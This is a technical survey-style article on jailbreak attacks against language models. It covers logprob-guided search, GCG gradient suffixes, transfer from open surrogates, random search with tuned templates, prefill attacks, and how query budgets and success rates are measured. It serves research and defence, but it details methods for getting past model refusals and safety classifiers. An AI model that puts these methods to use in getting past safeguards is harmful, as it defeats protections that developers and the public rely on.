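# White-box and black-box jailbreak attacks: what token probabilities add and how query limits shape the attacker's options

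## What an attacker can see and what a query costs

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Developers train models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude to refuse harmful requests, and some add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads inputs, outputs or both and blocks harmful exchanges. The early jailbreaks were simple. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts that role-playing as an unconstrained character was enough to get past GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety policies. Much of the later work automates the search with a program that submits a prompt, examines the reply, changes the prompt and tries again. How long that takes depends on how much the attacker can learn from each reply and how many replies the attacker can get before running out of money, time or accounts.

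### From logits to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

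Normally the user sees only the tokens picked. Some services also return the log-probability, or logprob, which is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. A logprob of 0.0 means a probability of 100%, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains, and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens. In one of the guide's examples, GPT-4o mini sorts a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut into one of four categories. Its top answer is "Art", at 97.23%. The logprobs also show "Sports" at 1.39%, which the one-word answer alone would not reveal.

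An imaginary model with a three-token vocabulary shows how much this helps an attacker. "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" open a refusal, and "Sure" opens a compliant answer. The attacker words the same harmful request in two ways, A and B.

| Token | A: logit | A: probability | A: logprob | B: logit | B: probability | B: logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 8.00 | 88.0% | −0.13 | 8.00 | 84.6% | −0.17 |
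| Unfortunately | 6.00 | 11.9% | −2.13 | 6.00 | 11.4% | −2.17 |
| Sure | 1.22 | 0.1% | −6.91 | 4.95 | 4.0% | −3.22 |

At temperature 0 both prompts produce "Sorry", so an attacker who sees only the text has no reason to prefer either. But the logprob of "Sure" is −6.91 with wording A and −3.22 with wording B, which makes "Sure" about forty times as likely with B. An attacker who sees logprobs can keep B, make a small change, and keep the change if the logprob rises again. This search can continue through many prompts, even while the model refuses all of them.

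If the service samples at random, an attacker could detect the same difference from text alone, but more slowly. About one reply in 1,000 to prompt A would begin with "Sure", compared with one in 25 to prompt B. The attacker would need 74 replies to B for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, whereas a single reply with logprobs would show its probability directly. Xu and colleagues similarly attribute the popularity of attacks that read scores to their highly informative feedback, which makes the search efficient. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports that, on real models, visible logits or visible reasoning reduce the number of queries needed by one to two orders of magnitude.

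The toy example makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A reply can open with "Sure" and still decline two sentences later, so the first token is only a proxy for success. A real vocabulary is also far larger than three tokens, and a service that returns logprobs gives them only for the few most likely tokens. If "Sure" is not among those, the attacker cannot read its logprob directly.

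### The ladder of access

What the attacker can read falls into four levels. The third column shows what each level would reveal about prompts A and B.

| Access | What the attacker reads | Prompts A and B | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and gradients | All the logits, and how each part of the prompt affects them | Users of open-weight models |
| Grey-box | Some numerical scores, such as logprobs | −6.91 and −3.22 | Some API customers |
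| Black-box | The returned text | "Sorry" both times | Chat users, other API customers |
| One-bit feedback | Whether the service blocked the request | "Blocked" both times | Users of a filtered service |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the developers of open-weight models publish them. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives Llama and Gemma as typical cases. Anyone who has the weights can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to any part of the prompt would change the score of the compliant answer. Gradients let an attacker rank many possible edits without trying each one, as the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack does. An attacker with the weights can also retrain the model. *SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that undo a model's safety training with a small set of malicious examples.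 Someone who can do that hardly needs a jailbreak, so white-box attacks matter most when the prompts they produce also work on models whose weights are secret.

Grey-box access depends on the provider and the model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its API (the interface through which other programs send requests to a model), describes an option that returns logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can use this option only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so users of those two models get no logprobs.

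Google has also stopped returning logprobs from its newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's cloud platform. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer, J_Kvt, reported on Google's forum that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply was that this is intended for all 3.X models. Anthropic offers a compatibility layer for customers who want to use Claude through OpenAI's software, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists a request for logprobs as "ignored" and the matching response field as always empty, so these customers get no token probabilities, just like someone using a chat window.

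Real filtered services return slightly more than one bit of feedback. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier cuts off one of Claude's replies, the API marks the response as a refusal and adds a label for the policy category involved. Refusals that Claude writes itself arrive as ordinary text, so a user can tell the two apart. But the user gets no sign of how close the request came to passing, which the kind of search described above needs.

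Researchers do not agree on what to call access that falls between seeing a model's weights and seeing only its text output. The random-search attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, uses token logprobs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, call it grey-box, while Xu and colleagues list it as black-box access with the help of a surrogate model. Zhao and colleagues count even partial access to logits as white-box, which would make the same attack white-box. *SoK* (2026), a second survey with that short title (for "systematization of knowledge"), covers jailbreaks of AI agents and excludes logits from black-box access by definition. Because of this disagreement, a table of "black-box" results may include both attacks that use token scores and attacks that do not.

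Below, grey-box means the attacker lacks the weights but can read some numerical scores, and black-box means the attacker sees only the model's text or less. The labels describe access to the target model, the one under attack, so an attacker who computes gradients on an open-weight surrogate and sends the resulting prompt to a closed chatbot is making a black-box attack on the chatbot.

### Counting attempts and successes

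Effort is measured in target calls, or queries. A target call is one response generated by the target model, including refusals and blocked replies. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts every response separately, even when one API request returns several. This is sensible because OpenAI's API accepts requests for up to 128 replies at once, so a study that counted requests could understate its queries by a factor of 128. The query budget, *B*, is the largest number of target calls allowed for one attack.

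A judge, which can be a rule but is usually another model, decides whether a response counts as a success. Park and colleagues used GPT-4, and He and colleagues used Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, for their main comparison. The judge's input should include the original harmful request and the response. Xu and colleagues leave out the jailbreak prompt because the rewriting may have made the intent unrecognisable.

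The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. With *n* requests and a budget of *B* calls for each,

ASR@B = (number of requests with at least one success in the first B calls) / n

A success rate means little without the query budget, because an attack that keeps varying its prompts will usually succeed on more requests when it is allowed more queries. The ranking of two attacks can also depend on the budget, as He and colleagues found for a pair whose order reversed when the budget rose from 5 calls to 100.

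Even with a stated budget, ASR gives full credit for a success on the last permitted call. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) makes this point and proposes a score that discounts each success by the square of the number of extra steps. He et al. report ASR alongside the average number of target calls, counting each failed request as using the full budget *B*.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) disputes an earlier evaluation in which jailbreaks on "political activities" had the highest success rate, over 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It objects that some of the supposedly harmful prompts are harmless, so answering them is not a failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends, as a control, giving the unchanged request to the same model as many times as the attack is allowed to try. It also recommends a final judge that was not used in the search, since a search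 can find answers that its own judge counts as successes but that contain nothing useful.

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on how the model is set up. Park and colleagues prepared attack prompts against seven open models in their default state, then reused them after adding a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) that described a personality and had nothing to do with safety. The logprob attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to as much as 58%, but a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% under one of the personalities. Requests without a jailbreak never succeeded, with or without a personality prompt, so the personality prompts alone did not make the models comply. Differences of a few points between studies with different set-ups therefore deserve little weight.

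### Four kinds of cost

An attack requires queries to the target model, computation and money, and it exposes the attacker to detection. An attacker can often reduce one of these by accepting more of another.

Computation covers everything that happens around the target call. A white-box attack computes gradients. Many black-box attacks use an attacker model to write or rewrite prompts and a judge to score the replies during the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that researchers report each of these separately and account for the length of responses. Some researchers instead add up all the arithmetic operations in a single total. Although He and colleagues grant that this total is useful for measuring computation, they object that two attacks with equal totals may differ widely in how often they contact the target, and that outsiders can only estimate the operations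 a closed model performs. They compare attacks by target calls and track calls to the attacker model separately. This seems right for black-box attacks but fits white-box attacks less well, because there the target runs on the attacker's own hardware and computation accounts for most of the resources used.

The price of an attack depends more on the amount of text generated than on the number of calls. OpenAI charges for the tokens generated across all the replies to a request, so a hundred one-line refusals cost much less than a hundred full answers. An attacker who rents the attacker model or the judge also pays for their output.

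Exposure to detection is the hardest of the four to quantify. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. Application developers can also include a stable identifier for each user in their API requests, to help OpenAI find the person behind a violation. Under rules like these, an attacker whose query is refused pays for the tokens and also adds to a record that can get the account closed. An attacker running an open-weight model locally leaves no such record, and can make thousands of failed attempts before sending anything to a closed model.

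## An attacker with the weights: Greedy Coordinate Gradient and transfer to other models

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard way to search for jailbreaks with a model's gradients. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it when people wrote most jailbreaks by hand and automatic methods often failed against chat models. GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and searches for a string of tokens, called the suffix, to add after it. The suffix mostly looks like gibberish to people. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 descendants of the method, and researchers still use the original as a baseline.

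### One step of the search

The program needs a number to push down. Zou and colleagues chose a target opening for the reply, one that agrees to the request and restates it ("Sure, here is", followed by the subject). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins this way:

loss = −(logprob of target token 1 + logprob of target token 2 + … + logprob of the last target token)

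Each logprob depends on the prompt and on the target tokens before it. In the three-token example above, with "Sure" as the whole target, the loss is 6.91 for wording A and 3.22 for wording B.

Zou and colleagues target the opening of the response because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, and because a harmful request has many possible answers, so the attack doesn't need to produce a specific one. The target restates the request because, if it were only "Sure", the program could succeed with a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

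With 20 positions in the suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to change a single token. Testing them all would take 640,000 forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model over the text. GCG tests far fewer:

1. It runs the model forward and then backward once. This gives the gradient, which estimates, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token stood there.
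2. At each position it keeps the tokens with the best estimates.
3. It picks a few hundred single-token changes at random from this shortlist.
4. It runs the model forward on each changed prompt, computes the exact loss, and adopts the change with the lowest.

The program then starts again from the new suffix. Zou and colleagues repeated this 500 times.

The fourth step is necessary because the gradient often mispredicts the effect of replacing a whole token. Inside the model, a token is a list of numbers with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at that point, so it predicts the effect of a small change to those numbers. Replacing a token is a large change, and the slope can vary along the way. Suppose the loss is 3.22, and the gradient predicts a fall of 2.0 for token P and 1.5 for token Q. The forward passes might show that P raises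 the loss to 3.60 while Q lowers it to 2.90. GCG would then choose Q, whereas a program that relied on the gradient alone would choose P.

AutoPrompt, an older method, also checks its candidates with forward passes, but it fixes one position in advance and considers changes only there. GCG considers every position at once, which raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 35% to 84% with the same number of candidates per step. For each method, Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. On Vicuna-7B, a weaker open model, the GCG suffix worked on 98% of the new requests.

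The early success rates should be read with some caution because they are not comparable with those from a modern judge. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) attributes its scoring rule to Zou and colleagues. The rule counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a rambling or useless reply can pass. Zou and colleagues themselves describe a stricter standard, a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which may take human judgment to assess.

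How much the gradient contributes is also unclear. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) replaced the candidate tokens chosen using the gradient with random ones and kept the rest of GCG unchanged. Against Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The result may not hold for jailbreaks, because the comparison covered only two of their four groups of tasks and tested prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. But it suggests that much of GCG's progress comes from trying many changes and measuring the loss exactly, which an attacker can sometimes do without the weights by using logprobs.

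### Counting the arithmetic

A June 2026 study measures the computation used by jailbreaks in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. It tests three attacks on ten open models, and each attack gets up to ten steps. The attacks are GCG, a set of ready-made templates, and an iterative attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. For each attack, the study plots how the share of requests that have succeeded grows with the computation used, and records how much computation it takes for that share to reach 50%.

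The usual estimate is that a forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token and a backward pass takes 4. For a model with *N* parameters, a prompt of *T* tokens and *C* candidate changes,

cost of one GCG step ≈ 6NT + 2NTC

With a 7-billion-parameter model, 100 tokens and 128 candidates, computing the gradient in one GCG step takes 6 × 7 billion × 100, or 4.2 trillion operations (4.2 TFLOPs). Checking the candidates takes 2 × 7 billion × 100 × 128, or 179.2 TFLOPs. The whole step takes about 183 TFLOPs, nearly all of it for checking candidates. Generating a 250-token reply with the same model takes 3.5 TFLOPs, so one GCG step takes as much compute as about 52 replies.

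As expected, GCG needed the most compute to reach 50% success on Qwen2.5-7B, at 399.7 TFLOPs, followed by iterative rewriting at 38.9 and templates at 22.8. Between the 0.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed grew about 20 times for GCG but only 2.8 times for templates. The researchers conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against compute-heavy attacks such as GCG and very little against those that need little compute.

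The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because most of the twentyfold increase in compute comes from running a bigger model. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so by the formula each step takes about 15 times as much compute. That leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for extra searching. The larger model was still harder to break, as GCG's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%.

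For templates, by contrast, the compute needed grew much less than 15 times, although their success rate fell slightly, from 99% to 94%. This makes sense only if much of the total does not depend on the target model's size. The obvious candidate is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that reads the reply after every step. If it read 2,000 tokens, a single judgment would take 32 TFLOPs, more than the 22.8 for templates on the 7B model, so the totals cannot include a judge reading that much. But they do seem to include some judging, because generating ten 250-token replies with the 0.5B model takes only 2.5 TFLOPs, and templates needed 8.2 to reach 50% success on it.

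The most likely explanation is that the researchers cut the judge's input to 1,000 characters per request and 1,500 per reply, roughly 600 tokens in total at most, plus the judge's instructions. A judge reading about 500 tokens uses 8 TFLOPs, close to the total for the small model. If this is right, most of what the study measures for templates on small models is compute used for grading, which a real attacker could do by reading the replies.

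Ten steps is also very short for GCG. Each step changes one token, so ten steps leave at least half of a 20-token suffix unchanged. At 183 TFLOPs a step, 399.7 TFLOPs covers little more than two steps, so half of the requests succeeded after hardly any search. On JailbreakBench, the study's second set of requests, GCG reached 50% on an 8-billion-parameter base model, without safety training, at 60 TFLOPs, which is less than one step requires. Either the real prompts were shorter than 100 tokens or many requests succeeded at the first attempt, before the search began. In both cases, the figures reflect how readily these models comply more than how well GCG works when it has time to run.

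Other researchers run the attack for much longer. *Claudini* allows between 10^17 and 10^18 operations per attack, whereas ten steps of the worked example use about 1.8 × 10^15. At that rate, 10^17 operations would allow about 550 steps, close to the 500 that Zou and colleagues ran. Runs of this length need only modest hardware. Hofer and colleagues ran 800 steps against Qwen3-4B in about an hour and a half on one data-centre GPU.

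*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) also counted FLOPs but ranked the attacks differently. It largely used the settings of HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Across ten open models, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests on average, iterative rewriting on 13%, and random search, which edits a suffix without gradients, on 89%. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded on 36% and rewriting on 4%. Every model had a system prompt that told it to be safe, which may have hurt rewriting more than the other attacks. The compute needed to reach 50% success cannot be measured for an attack that never reaches it, so rewriting's tenfold advantage over GCG on Qwen2.5-7B should not be assumed to hold for other models.

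GCG is no longer the best attack available to someone with the weights. *Claudini* used AI agents to write and test new attack algorithms, starting from 33 existing ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing algorithm got past the model 47.5% of the time and the best new one 80%, with the same computation. Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning parts of older methods. The amount of computation an attack takes with GCG is therefore an upper limit on what a well-informed attacker needs.

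### Moving the search offline

A transfer attack finds a suffix on an open-weight surrogate and uses it on a different target model. The search takes hundreds of thousands of forward passes, but they all run on the surrogate, so it requires no calls to the target.

Zou and colleagues developed their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, and tried them on 388 requests. Their results on three closed models were:

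| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Request, asking for a reply that starts "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Request with the better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Request with up to four suffixes, tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

The last row is a success rate within four target calls, an extremely small number for an automated attack. (The paper's text also gives 53.6% for GPT-4, and "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. The 46.9% is the figure with a clearly stated method.)

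Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models did so much worse than Claude 2 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a rough copy of the model under attack. They also found that the transfer rate rose during the first half of a run and then fell, even though the loss on the surrogates kept improving, because the suffix was becoming too specific to them. An attacker who watches only the surrogates cannot see this peak, so some calls to the target are still useful for deciding when to stop.

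The June 2026 study simulated the same approach with Qwen3-8B as the target. Suffixes from the surrogate succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate climbed over the first few steps and then levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign that more computation would not have helped, but ten steps seem too few to establish that. It is also unclear which surrogate they used, because it is listed as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the text and as a different model in the main results table. Qwen3-8B is an open model from the same developer as Qwen2.5, so this is an easier test than an attack on an unrelated closed model.

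Much of the newer work on gradient attacks still relies on old target models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-3.5 as its only proprietary model. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix optimized on Vicuna-7B, the same favourable pairing as in 2023. Its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were higher than GCG's but still low.

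Hofer and colleagues provide a better test, although for prompt injection. They took suffixes that had already worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The suffixes succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models, below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since every suffix had succeeded on Qwen3-4B at least once, these rates, if anything, overstate how well the attack transfers. An attack that queried GPT-5 directly and rewrote its text after each reply did somewhat better than the transferred suffixes did on that model, succeeding close to 5% of the time.

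Gibberish suffixes have another disadvantage against a closed service, because the provider can screen for text that no person would write. Boreiko and colleagues built such a filter from counts of word fragments in a trillion tokens of text, and it stopped almost all ordinary GCG suffixes. But an attacker who knows about the filter can get around it. When they changed GCG to choose only substitutions that would pass the filter, its average success rate fell only from 28% to 24%.

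Attacks in ordinary language may transfer better. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used an automated, gradient-free search to develop simulated conversations that broke gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The 40 conversations with the highest harm scores were then tried unchanged on GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, where they succeeded "at high rates". This is the strongest recent evidence for transfer to closed models, but two of the three targets also come from OpenAI, and gpt-oss-120B also served as the judge.

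How well an attack transfers seems to depend a good deal on how hard the surrogate is to break. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), none of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. This is a problem for an attacker who hopes to practise on an easy open model, because the attacks that transfer best come from the models that are hardest to break. In this competition those models were closed, so an attacker had to query a closed model to find such attacks.

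An attack that transfers weakly can still shorten the search by giving the attacker a starting point, though the attacker still has to query the target. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacker model against GPT-5.6-Terra, then tested it without further training on the more robust GPT-5.6-Sol. It achieved a prompt injection in 2.9% of cases with one attempt and 7.3% with ten. An earlier version of the attacker had started at a similar level against Terra, 6.1% with ten attempts, and training against Terra raised that to 45.0%. The researchers expect that training against Sol might work too, but they could not afford the queries.

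Matt Fredrikson, one of GCG's inventors, still gives an account of transfer that is more favorable to attackers. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* introduces him with jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". That describes the 2023 experiments well, but the evidence suggests that gradient-built suffixes don't transfer so readily to closed models released since 2025. Whether conversational attacks do is still an open question.

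When the target has open weights, the attacker doesn't need to transfer an attack from another model, and no provider limits the number of queries. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three attack strategies succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every category. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model instead of jailbreaking it. Rate limits and account closures affect them only if the model is too large for their own machines and they have to rent access from a company that runs it.

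## An attacker with log-probabilities: random search on GPT-4o and Llama

An attacker without the weights cannot compute gradients, but logprobs still show whether a change to the prompt helped. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) describes an attack that uses this measurement. The attack combines a prompt template, which a person adapts to the target model, with an automatic search for a suffix. The paper reports a 100% success rate on GPT-4o, three sizes of Llama-2 and several other open models.

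### Keeping whatever raises the score

The template is a block of instructions with a gap for the harmful request. A suffix of 25 tokens follows the request, and the program changes only this suffix:

1. It replaces a few neighbouring tokens, at a random position, with others.
2. It sends the whole prompt to the target model and reads the logprob of "Sure" as the first token of the reply.
3. If the logprob has risen, it keeps the change. If not, it goes back to the previous suffix.

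It then repeats the three steps. This is random search, a method from the 1960s. Continuing the three-token example, suppose the attacker starts from wording B, where "Sure" has a logprob of −3.22:

| Try | Logprob of "Sure" | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3.22 | 4.0% | |
| 1 | −3.60 | 2.7% | Discard |
| 2 | −2.90 | 5.5% | Keep |
| 3 | −3.05 | 4.7% | Discard |
| 4 | −2.10 | 12.2% | Keep |

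In four calls, the attacker has tripled the chance that the reply begins with "Sure", though the model still refuses. Once the logprob rises above −0.69, "Sure" has a probability of more than half, so the reply at temperature 0 must begin with it.

Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts because random search can get stuck at a suffix that no small change improves. This caps the attack at 100,000 target calls per request, although they found that one restart was usually enough. Each call can be short, since the program needs only the first token of the reply before checking a full answer.

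GCG tests several hundred changes at each step, whereas random search tests one, chosen at random without a gradient. At 512 candidates a step, GCG would use up 10,000 trials in about 20 steps, so random search uses far fewer trials than a normal GCG run.

It can do so partly because the template tells the model how to begin its answer, which makes "Sure" more likely before the search starts. On a commercial service, the template must also get "Sure" among the few most likely tokens, or the program has no logprob to improve.

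### What the template and the reused suffix contribute

The main test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The Llama models had a system prompt that told them to be safe.

On Llama-2-7B, the template alone never worked. Adding random search raised the success rate to about half (the paper gives 48% in the text and 50% in a table). The rate reached 100% only when the search began with a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this self-transfer because the attack reuses a suffix from one request for another on the same model.

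Self-transfer helps because random search depends heavily on the starting suffix. From an arbitrary suffix, nearly every small change may leave the model just as likely to refuse. A suffix that has already broken the model on one request is a better starting point, and it often works on other requests with little or no change. Suffixes also transferred to some extent between sizes of Llama-2, though Andriushchenko and colleagues got the best results by repeating the procedure for each size.

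With a reused suffix, most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations, a small fraction of the 10,000 allowed. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, measured the average number of queries on a different and harder set of 100 requests, with Llama-3-70B as the judge:

| Target model | Success rate | Average queries | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 89% | 2 | 3,000 |
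| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 3 | 3,000 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 25 | 20,000 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 78% | about 1,000 | 515,000 |

GCG succeeded on 3% of the same requests on Llama-2-7B, using 256,000 queries per request. The comparison favors random search, which looks about 10,000 times as efficient, because GCG started from scratch on every request, whereas random search started with a hand-tuned template and a suffix found earlier. Chao and colleagues state that their averages exclude the queries used to develop the template and suffix.

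How much this omission matters depends on how many requests the attacker has. If finding the first suffix for Llama-2 took one full run of 10,000 calls, spreading them over 100 requests would add 100 calls to each and raise the average from 25 to 125. An attacker with only one request would need all 10,000 calls for it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends separately reporting the calls made while constructing an attack, which would let readers work out the calls per request in both cases.

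On GPT-4 the search needed many queries even with this head start. Each query used about 500 tokens, probably because the program had to resend the long template each time. PAIR, an attack in which another model rewrites the request in ordinary language, succeeded on 34% of the requests on GPT-4 but needed only 51 queries on average. Random search succeeded a little over twice as often but used about 20 times as many queries. On Llama-2-7B, PAIR failed on every request.

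Logprobs guide the search on each request. They can also help an attacker write the template beforehand, by showing whether a new instruction brings the model closer to complying. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned their instructions one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The finished template broke that model on all 50 requests without any search, and it became the starting point for attacks on other models. If a provider stops returning logprobs, attackers can no longer run the search, but templates they have already tuned may still work.

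Some models needed their own template. R2D2 is an open model whose developers trained it to resist GCG, and the best earlier attack had succeeded on 61% of a different set of requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that R2D2 was unusually sensitive to prompts containing an example of the unwanted behaviour, and with such a prompt random search succeeded on 100% of requests. They call the attack adaptive because it is tailored to the model in this way. The tailoring takes a person's time, which query counts don't include.

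The template may also explain why this attack does better than GCG against filters that look for gibberish, even though both attacks use gibberish suffixes. A 25-token suffix is a small part of a prompt that is otherwise ordinary English, so the prompt as a whole looks fairly normal. When Chao and colleagues added such a filter, the success rate of the random-search prompts fell only from 90% to 73% on Llama-2-7B and from 78% to 70% on GPT-4.

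### How far to trust the 100%

GPT-4 is a reasonable but imperfect judge. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 90.3% of the time and wrongly marked 10% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. The phrase-matching rule from the early GCG work wrongly marked 64.2% of them. Such errors matter more when an attack uses restarts, because the judge can make one on every new answer.

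Andriushchenko and colleagues dealt with this by reading all the answers themselves. They found many false positives only on Claude 2.1, so the other results probably reflect real jailbreaks. Fifty requests is still a small sample. If they were a random draw from all such requests, 50 successes out of 50 would rule out true success rates below about 94%, at the 95% confidence level. The lower figures on JailbreakBench come from harder requests and a different judge, so they don't contradict the original ones.

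The 2% that Park and colleagues measured on Llama-2-7B in its default state is harder to reconcile with those results, since the 50 requests and the judge, GPT-4, were the same. Leaving out self-transfer could explain a fall to about 50%, but not to 2%. A shorter search or a different system prompt might account for the rest. The attack's inventors reached 100% by adapting it to each model, so other people running it won't necessarily get the same result.

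### Claude and prefilling

Claude's API returned no logprobs, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not use random search on it. They used two other methods and again report a 100% success rate, on six Claude models from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 20% of the successes on Claude 2.1 were false positives, so the real rate for that model is nearer 80%.

On five of the six models, the substitute was prefilling. Some APIs let a customer write the beginning of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers use this to make an answer follow a fixed format, for example, but an attacker can use it to start the reply with an agreement to help.

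The probability that a model gives a harmful answer with a particular opening is a product of two terms:

P(opening and harmful answer) = P(opening | prompt) × P(harmful answer | prompt, opening)

Random search uses logprobs to try to raise the first term, the probability that the response starts with "Sure". Prefilling sets that term to 1 without a search, so an attacker who can prefill doesn't need to know how likely "Sure" was. The attack's success still depends on the second term.

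Later experiments show how much that second term varies. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five open models by supplying the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. This succeeded 49.6% of the time on average. A new form of safety training cut the average to 21.7%, but Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers in more than 83% of cases.

An attacker who tries many different openings does much better. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of opening, with five variants of each, on 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a success only when two judges agreed. For most of the large recent models, the best single kind of opening succeeded within five calls on between 74% of requests (GLM-4.7) and more than 90%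 (Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, among others). With all 115 openings, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model, and 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking.

As a control, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next rarely complied, so prefilling accounts for nearly all of the attack's success on those models. But an updated DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests at least once without a prefill, so prefilling accounts for much less of the attack's success on that model. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

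Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its replies. The provider of a closed model can forbid prefilling, as Anthropic has on some newer models. According to the *Model Migration Guide* for Claude developers, requests with a prefilled reply return an error on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the same can happen on Claude Haiku 5.5. The method that broke most of the Claude models in 2024 is therefore unavailable on these three, whether or not they would resist it.

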